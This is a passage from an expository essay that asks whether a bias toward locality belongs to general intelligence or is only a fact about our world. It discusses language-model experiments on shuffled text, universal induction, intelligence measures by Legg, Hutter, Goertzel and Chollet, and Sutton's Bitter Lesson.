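| Whole sentence shuffled | 4.60 | 65 |

A four-layer Transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, were trained on each text, and both predicted worse as the 4-local entropy rose. For each kind of network, a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in log loss. Results were similar on the collection of text that Kallini and colleagues had used.

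This relation is very close, but the reorderings differ in more than locality. Each window in a sentence has its own random order, so a network has to learn several orders at once. Bowers and Mitchell make the same objection about shuffling whole sentences. Larger windows also allow more possible orders. The entropy and the number of bits in the last column therefore rise together in the shuffled texts, which are 120 of the 124 texts. Putting every second token first is a better test because it separates neighbours by one simple rule. This made English only a little harder to learn in Kallini and colleagues' experiment.

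### A bias of the network, or too little data?

Someya and colleagues repeated the test on artificial languages from *probabilistic finite-state automata*. Each automaton has a limited number of states. It prints a symbol with a probability that depends on its current state, moves to another state and eventually stops. They generated 225 automata with 16 to 32 states and 32 to 64 symbols, and trained both kinds of network on 20,000 strings from each. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could subtract the unavoidable part of the log loss and compare only the excess.

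Higher m-local entropy was again correlated with higher excess loss, but much more weakly. For automata of the same size, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM and from 0.29 to 0.86 for the Transformer. Based on the squares of these correlations, m-local entropy accounts for 1 to 49 per cent of the variation in excess loss for the LSTM and 8 to 74 per cent for the Transformer.

Subtracting the unavoidable loss does not hold randomness constant. If an automaton spreads its probability over many next symbols, any learner needs more examples to estimate those probabilities. Some of the correlation could therefore come from differences in randomness rather than locality.

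Limited data may also contribute to the result for newspaper text. In a language with 1,000 equally common words in random order, a given word would occur about 5,000 times in 5 million words, but a given two-word sequence only about 5 times. Real text repeats phrases far more often, and shuffling breaks many of them up. Someya and colleagues estimated m-local entropy from the same text it describes, so their estimates partly measure this repetition. A low value means that short sequences recur often, which helps any learner that works by counting examples.

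Yet a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. For universal induction, a fixed reordering is a short program, and its length adds to the total loss only once. Even separate random orders for every sentence length up to 40 tokens take only about 2,700 bits to list. By comparison, a network that loses an extra 0.1 bits per token loses an extra 500,000 bits over 5 million tokens. Bowers and Mitchell are right that the hard languages are more complex, but the difference in program length is tiny.

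The forecasts can also be hard to compute. If a shuffled sentence starts with its original seventh word, the ideal forecast has to average over everything that could have come before that word. Ordinary English rarely requires this. A network of limited size may fail to make such forecasts even if it has enough data to identify the shuffled order.

The experiments show that these networks learn locally predictable languages more easily, which is an inductive bias in the broad sense, but they do not show that the networks are biased toward nearness itself. Someya and colleagues call their own analysis correlational. Yang and colleagues repeated part of Kallini and colleagues' experiment with a tenth of the text and found the same ranking of languages, so the ranking does not depend on one particular amount of data. A cleaner test would be to train networks on pairs like the two tiny languages,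 whose rules differ only in distance, and measure how many more examples the networks need to learn the distant rule.

### Where could a Transformer's preference come from?

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs favour recent words because of their structure. Transformers have no such built-in bias, because attention by itself does not depend on how far apart words are.

Most Transformers therefore add a *position encoding* to each word, a list of numbers that identifies its place in the text. Someya and colleagues used the encoding from the original Transformer of 2017, which consists of sines and cosines of the position $t$ at many frequencies $\omega_i$. Multiplying the encodings of two positions number by number and adding up the results gives

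$$p_t\cdot p_s=\sum_i\cos\big(\omega_i(t-s)\big),$$

which depends only on the distance between them. With the standard frequencies and 768 numbers per position, the result for positions one place apart is 97 per cent of its value for identical positions. It is 68 per cent for positions ten places apart and 44 per cent for positions a hundred places apart.

Neighbouring positions thus have similar representations from the start. But attention compares them using weights that start out random, so the network does not automatically attend more to nearby words. GPT-2 starts with even less information about distance, because it learns a separate list of numbers for each position, as the vision transformer does.

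Kallini and colleagues also trained GPT-2 without position encodings, and their main findings remained the same. Such a network can still learn about order because each word receives information only from itself and the words before it, so later words have more words to draw on. The preference for local languages does not require position encodings, though they may strengthen it.

Kallini and colleagues attribute the models' preference for local patterns to the training task, which is to predict each word from those before it. This task sets the direction of prediction, but it rewards a correct prediction equally whether the useful clue was one word back or fifty. It would favour nearby clues only in combination with something else, such as short sequences that recur often enough to learn from, or limits on what the network can compute. The similar results for LSTMs and Transformers also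 suggest a cause that the two share, rather than a feature of attention.

A model trained on ordinary text may also learn to rely on nearby words, even if nothing in its design favours them. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers learned to favour recent symbols from data in which recent symbols mattered most, and recent words also tend to matter most in ordinary text. This cannot directly explain why shuffled text is harder to learn, since the networks trained on it started from random weights and never saw ordinary English. Futrell and Hahn similarly attribute the success of language models to the structure of human language, which they say makes the next word relatively easy to predict.

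## Is locality a principle of intelligence or a fact about our world?

Researchers who build locality into general learners disagree about what kind of assumption it is. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016) treats it as part of general learning. The paper assumes that the world is mostly predictable and that things close in time are also close in space, and calls this "probably the most important ingredient" of a general-purpose learning procedure. *ToyArchitecture* (2019), which describes a design for a learning agent, takes similar assumptions from the real world because learning in an arbitrary complex environment is intractable. It assumes that an event mostly influences events at similar locations, and that successive observations share more information than distant ones. Both assumptions are soft, so distant events may still interact occasionally.

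According to *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View*, John Stuart Mill tried to turn induction into deduction by adding principles about the world, such as "the future resembles the past". Locality could be another such principle, but we would need evidence that it is true, and a learner can't draw conclusions from evidence without already having some bias.

If locality is a principle of intelligence in its own right, rather than a useful fact, it should do well on three tests:

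1. Does it help in every environment?
2. Would a universal learner lack it?
3. Can any practical learner do without it?

### Does nearness help everywhere?

A locality bias doesn't help in every environment. In the row of cells that copied values from 337 places away, a learner that looked back only five places could do no better than guess. But no preference helps in every environment. The no-free-lunch theorems show that even a preference for short programs gives no advantage on average if all possible data sets count equally.

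A fairer test includes only environments with a computable pattern. In these environments, universal induction loses only a limited number of bits more than any computable predictor, whereas the excess loss of a learner with a hard locality bias can grow without limit.

A soft bias can be almost harmless. Suppose a learner gives half its initial weight to a predictor $L$ that expects nearby things to be related, and half to the universal prior:

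$$B(x)=\tfrac12L(x)+\tfrac12M(x).$$

$B$ assigns any data at least half the probability that $M$ or $L$ assigns it, so its total log loss is at most 1 bit higher than either's. If $L$ is the 80,000-bit image classifier from the earlier comparison, $B$'s loss could be up to about 80,000 bits lower than $M$'s on photographs, and would be at most 1 bit higher on data without local structure.

The same guarantee would hold if $L$ were replaced by a predictor that expects effects exactly one week after their causes, so it doesn't depend on locality. If a thousand different predictors shared half of the weight equally, the mixture would lose at most 11 bits compared with the best of them. The guarantee covers only prediction, and an agent with an unlucky prior may never take the actions that would correct it.

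### Does anyone have to tell a universal learner?

Universal induction starts with only a mild preference for short distances. Hutter names Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman as thinkers whose ideas are enough to construct a universal agent. Those ideas include a preference for simplicity, the rule of keeping every consistent hypothesis, and a method for planning, but none of them concerns nearness.

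In his 2003 paper, Hutter argues that designers don't need to build extra knowledge into AIXI, because they can present it in the first few cycles, in any format that a short program can interpret. If the extra knowledge is $z$ and the true environment is $\mu$, the limit on the total squared prediction error becomes roughly proportional to $K(\mu\mid z)$ instead of $K(\mu)$. $K(\mu\mid z)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ when given $z$ as input. If an environment takes 100,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 20,000 with the help of a physics textbook, the limit falls by about four fifths.

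A universal learner therefore lacks a strong locality bias only at first, since it can acquire one from a short message or from data. Its loss in the meantime is limited because any built-in bias can give only a bounded advantage.

Hutter admits that someone could also put special-purpose algorithms into the first observation. It would then be "cheating" to say that the agent started without them, so he calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp". For example, the code for a convolutional layer is the same whether a programmer installs it or the agent receives it as its first input.

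For a real learner, however, the difference matters a great deal. AIXI has unlimited computing time, so it can immediately use any relevant statement to improve its predictions. An untrained network given the sentence "nearby pixels are related" could not use it. Hutter therefore recommends special-purpose methods for practical systems.

Hutter makes another exception for robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves too little time to learn about charging. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, as animals do. Simpler animals rely more on reflexes and innate behaviour, while humans have years of protected childhood to learn.

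### What might evolution have stored?

Hutter also considers a more serious problem involving $\Omega$, the probability that a universal machine eventually stops if coin tosses determine its program. The first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ are enough to work out which programs of up to $n$ bits ever stop, a question that no general method can answer. A computer can approach $\Omega$ by running more and more programs, but the time it needs to get $n$ digits right grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

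Hutter suggests that evolution, with its enormous computational power, could have stored something like $\Omega$ in our genes, and that this information guides human reasoning. A short learning algorithm might then take far too long to become intelligent. Engineers could copy the information from our genes or brains, but Hutter says they would still lack the important part, a way to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence, because that would be impossible in principle.

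The literal version of this idea is hard to defend. Hutter believes that the world relevant to humans is mainly computable, and a computable process could have found only the first few digits of $\Omega$ in the time available. But genes could still hold short facts that took a very long search to find. The human genome has room for many such facts, with about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes.

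Locality is a poor example of such a fact, because a programmer can express it in one line of code and networks have learned it from photographs in ordinary training runs.

### Efficiency or capability?

In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) propose treating perception, memory, attention and planning as additions to a universal learner. In their view, these functions reduce the computation and experience the learner needs but don't enable it to do anything new. Without them, it might have to repeat the whole of evolution. A faster processor would not solve this, because the learner would still have to take too many actions in the real world.

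Potapov and colleagues' clearest case is perception. A direct search for a program that describes an image of millions of bits would have to consider far more than $10^{100{,}000}$ candidates. They suggest dividing the data into parts and describing each part separately. The learner first extracts the information the parts share, which they call a *representation*, to avoid repeating it in each description.

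Suppose a picture has 100 patches, and each takes 500 bits to describe, of which 300 are the same for every patch. Describing the patches separately takes 50,000 bits. Storing the shared information once reduces this to $300+100\times200=20{,}300$. Once the learner has the shared information, it can search for each patch's remaining 200 bits separately. That leaves about $100\times2^{200}$ candidates, vastly fewer than the $2^{20{,}000}$ for all the patches together, but still far too many to try one by one.

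The method works only if the parts are nearly independent once the shared information is known. In photographs, patches of adjacent pixels meet this condition better than sets of pixels chosen at random, so the learner can use locality to decide where to divide the picture. Potapov and colleagues want such biases to shift the universal prior without excluding any model, as in the mixture $B$.

The distinction between efficiency and capability is useful to a designer, because more time or data can make up for inefficiency but cannot restore a hypothesis that the design excludes. One can object that the distinction disappears in practice, since nobody would say that a machine can recognise a face if it needs $10^{100{,}000}$ steps to do so. Potapov and colleagues accept much of this objection, and write that the universal core may be "almost invisible" under the bias it needs.

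Potapov and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that no combination of non-universal functions can produce universal intelligence. Schmidhuber points out in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that one can view an ordinary microprocessor as a sparsely connected network of very simple units. With enough memory, the whole network is a universal computer, even though no single unit is. Potapov and colleagues are discussing learning methods rather than logic gates, but they don't show why connecting limited methods could never remove the limits.

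### Can a practical learner do without it?

Practical learners such as the single-pixel transformer and GRPO already work without particular kinds of locality. But the transformer needed far more computation, and GRPO's equal credit assignment becomes very noisy in long answers.

*2006*, Schmidhuber's (2007) essay on the history of AI, describes a similar problem with methods that predict from a fixed window of recent inputs. They are "bound to fail" if something relevant happened before the window, but a large window requires too many adjustable parameters. Schmidhuber favours recurrent networks, which can learn what to keep in memory. His *New Millennium AI* describes a test in which an LSTM had to learn strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. After training on strings with at most ten of each letter, it handled strings with a thousand, and with an improved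 training method, ten million. An LSTM passes information only from one step to the next, so a learner whose wiring is local in time can still learn a relation that spans millions of steps.

The 2007 essay doesn't treat nearness as a principle, and it warns that heuristics "lack staying power" while theorems last. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, asks which useful theorems designers should give a self-improving machine so that it doesn't have to prove them from scratch. He suggests looking for an answer in machines that reward themselves for learning how the world works. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, writes that universal agents make optimal use of prior information when they have it, and in many cases learn to perform optimally without it. Both works allow for knowledge about the world but don't make it part of intelligence itself.

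No learner can avoid locality in its own hardware. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that are part of their environment and subject to its limits on time and space. Schmidhuber says that physics pushes efficient computers towards many processors with many short wires and few long ones (FastML, *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*). A signal can travel at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a computer waits twice as long for an answer, it can reach at most eight times as much memory, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

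Hardware locality doesn't require a learner to assume that nearby events in the world are related. It can store two events that happened a week apart in adjacent memory cells. Limited time and memory do force it to ignore most possible relations, but it could choose what to keep by how recent events were, how surprising they were, or whether they came before a reward. A practical learner therefore needs some restriction on the relations it considers, and locality is one that often suits the physical world.

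### Intelligence relative to a world

Whether locality belongs to intelligence also depends on how one defines intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter write their universal measure as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu2^{-K(\mu)}V^\pi_\mu.$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected reward of an agent with policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The weights depend on program length, so the measure favours our world only to the extent that it is simple.

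The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replaces these weights with the environments and goals that an agent is likely to face. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes his definition of intelligence as the capability to achieve goals "relative to prior distributions over goal and environment space". Leaving out details about time, one can write it as

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^\pi_{\mu,g},$$

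where $\nu$ gives the probability of each environment and $\gamma$ the weight of each goal $g$ within it. In another version, Goertzel adjusts the result for the computing resources the agent uses.

Suppose an agent with a locality bias scores 0.9 in worlds where causes are near their effects and 0.3 in others, while an agent without the bias scores 0.6 everywhere. If nine worlds in ten are local, the biased agent averages 0.84 and is more intelligent than the unbiased one. If only one in ten is local, it averages 0.36 and is less intelligent. On Goertzel's definition, locality is therefore part of general intelligence for agents in our world but not for agents in every world.

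A critic could object that this makes any specialist generally intelligent under a suitable distribution, such as one of cold rooms for a thermostat. Goertzel addresses this with a separate measure of breadth, which is high only if the agent is competent across many different environments. The universal measure also involves an arbitrary choice, since Leike and Hutter showed that changing the reference machine can reverse its rankings of agents.

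In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) accepts that prediction and reward are closely connected with intelligence in humans and animals, but questions mathematical theories that extend this connection far beyond them. His definition of intelligence includes facts about our world such as locality, so it doesn't show that locality is more than such a fact.

### Core knowledge

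François Chollet separates intelligence from the knowledge a learner starts with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the score for one task is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

The difficulty is high if the training examples reveal little about the solution. Priors are the relevant information a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Chollet defines all three in terms of program length. The table applies the simplified formula to made-up numbers, with a difficulty of 0.6.

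| Learner and task | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No locality bias, any task | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Locality bias, local task | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Locality bias, task that is not local | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

Under Chollet's formula, a built-in bias improves the score only if it reduces the experience an agent needs by more than it adds to the agent's priors. Locality therefore counts as knowledge, which can make learning more efficient but does not raise the score by itself.

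Chollet wants machines and people to start with similar priors so that comparisons between them are fair. He takes the human priors from *core knowledge*, a theory developed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. According to this theory, infants begin with a few basic systems for understanding objects, agents, numbers and geometry. They expect an object to hold together and to move along a continuous path. They also have a locality bias, because they expect one object to affect another only through contact.

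Adults show a similar bias in space and time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a shape that moved until it reached a second shape, which then moved off. If the second shape started immediately, people saw the first one push it. If there was a pause of about a fifth of a second, they usually no longer saw a push.

In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble found that six-month-old infants also react differently when such a collision includes a pause. But infants that age have been awake for about 2,000 hours, so they could have learned the difference. A 2013 study by Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues is better evidence that the bias is innate. Newborns looked longer at an immediate collision than at a delayed one, though this doesn't show that they understand causes.

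Amanda Woodward and colleagues reported in 1993 that seven-month-olds expected objects, but not people, to need contact before they moved. This makes sense because a person can respond to a voice from across the room. As with the rats that linked illness to flavour, the useful bias depends on the kind of event.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply because nobody can compute program lengths exactly, let alone measure how much a large trained network already knows. As a practical alternative, he created the ARC puzzles, which are meant to require only core knowledge. General language models now solve most of the harder puzzles without an architecture designed for grids, but his formula would lower their scores for what they learned about space during training.

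Another possible objection is that human priors are an arbitrary standard. Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding the longest one, although the two problems are similar for a computer. An ability that looks general therefore seems to depend on a preference for nearby points.

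### Does more computation make built-in knowledge obsolete?

Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should not build in what they know about the world, including simple ideas about space and objects, but only general methods for discovering such things. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, and that methods that can use more computation eventually do better. His examples include chess, where massive search beat programs based on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract.

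One objection comes from Sutton's own account of computer vision, in which modern networks have discarded hand-designed edge detectors and keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution is itself built-in knowledge, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a reply the same year. Temporal-difference learning also usually relies on the recency heuristic.

Vision transformers later did without convolution, as a defender of Sutton could say his argument predicts. But the convolutional networks that Samuel Smith and colleagues trained on billions of pictures matched vision transformers using a similar amount of computation. Locality had become less necessary, but it had not made the networks perform worse.

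Sutton's argument also depends on computation becoming cheaper, but cheaper computation does not always make it faster to gather experience in the physical world. If a robot needs a million attempts at a task and each takes a minute, the attempts will take almost two years, however fast its processor is.

### When distance means little

In a file system, the position of data on a disk is a poor guide to what belongs together, because one document may occupy blocks in many places. The number of steps through folders and links is a better measure of distance. But if we add a link whenever two files turn out to be related, "near" means "related", and the claim that near things are related is true by definition. A locality bias makes a prediction only if the learner has a measure of distance before it knows which things are related.

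Time has a clearer meaning in a file system, because people and programs often reuse files they opened recently. Computers therefore keep recent data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and often make room by removing the data that has gone unused the longest. This rule fails completely if, for example, a cache holds three blocks and a program reads blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a repeating loop. The rule always removes the block that the program will read next, so the cache never helps. If the most recently used block were removed instead, two out of three later requests would find their block in the cache. In 2003, Nimrod Megiddo and Dharmendra Modha published a method that learns from the requests how to weigh recency against frequency of use. This is close to what Potapov and colleagues recommend, because recency remains a preference that the data can weaken.

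In markets, a learner might have to use very noisy data to discover the right measure of distance. Suppose each of 500 companies has five others whose share prices help predict its own. Listing these links takes about 19,000 bits. If they raise the accuracy of daily forecasts of whether a share will rise or fall from 50 to 55 per cent, they save only about 900 bits a year across all 500 companies. The links would have to stay the same for about 21 years to save as many bits as the list takes. Sorting the companies into ten industries takes only about 1,700 bits. If the industries captured the same relations, they would save that many bits in less than two years. Goertzel would call a learner that started with the industries more intelligent in this market, while Chollet would count the industries as priors.

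Encryption is designed to remove useful distances. With a modern cipher such as AES, changing one bit of a message changes about half the bits in the corresponding encrypted block, so a learner can't predict a bit from its neighbours. A locality bias is useless inside such a block, but without the key, so is every other practical bias.

A 128-bit key adds very little to a program's length, so AIXI could learn to read the messages from little data, as with RSA. A computer testing $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. If somebody supplied the key in the first cycle, as Hutter proposes for extra knowledge, an ordinary laptop with the decryption program could read the messages at once. Here, 128 bits of knowledge about one environment help more than any amount of computation that Sutton's general methods could realistically use.
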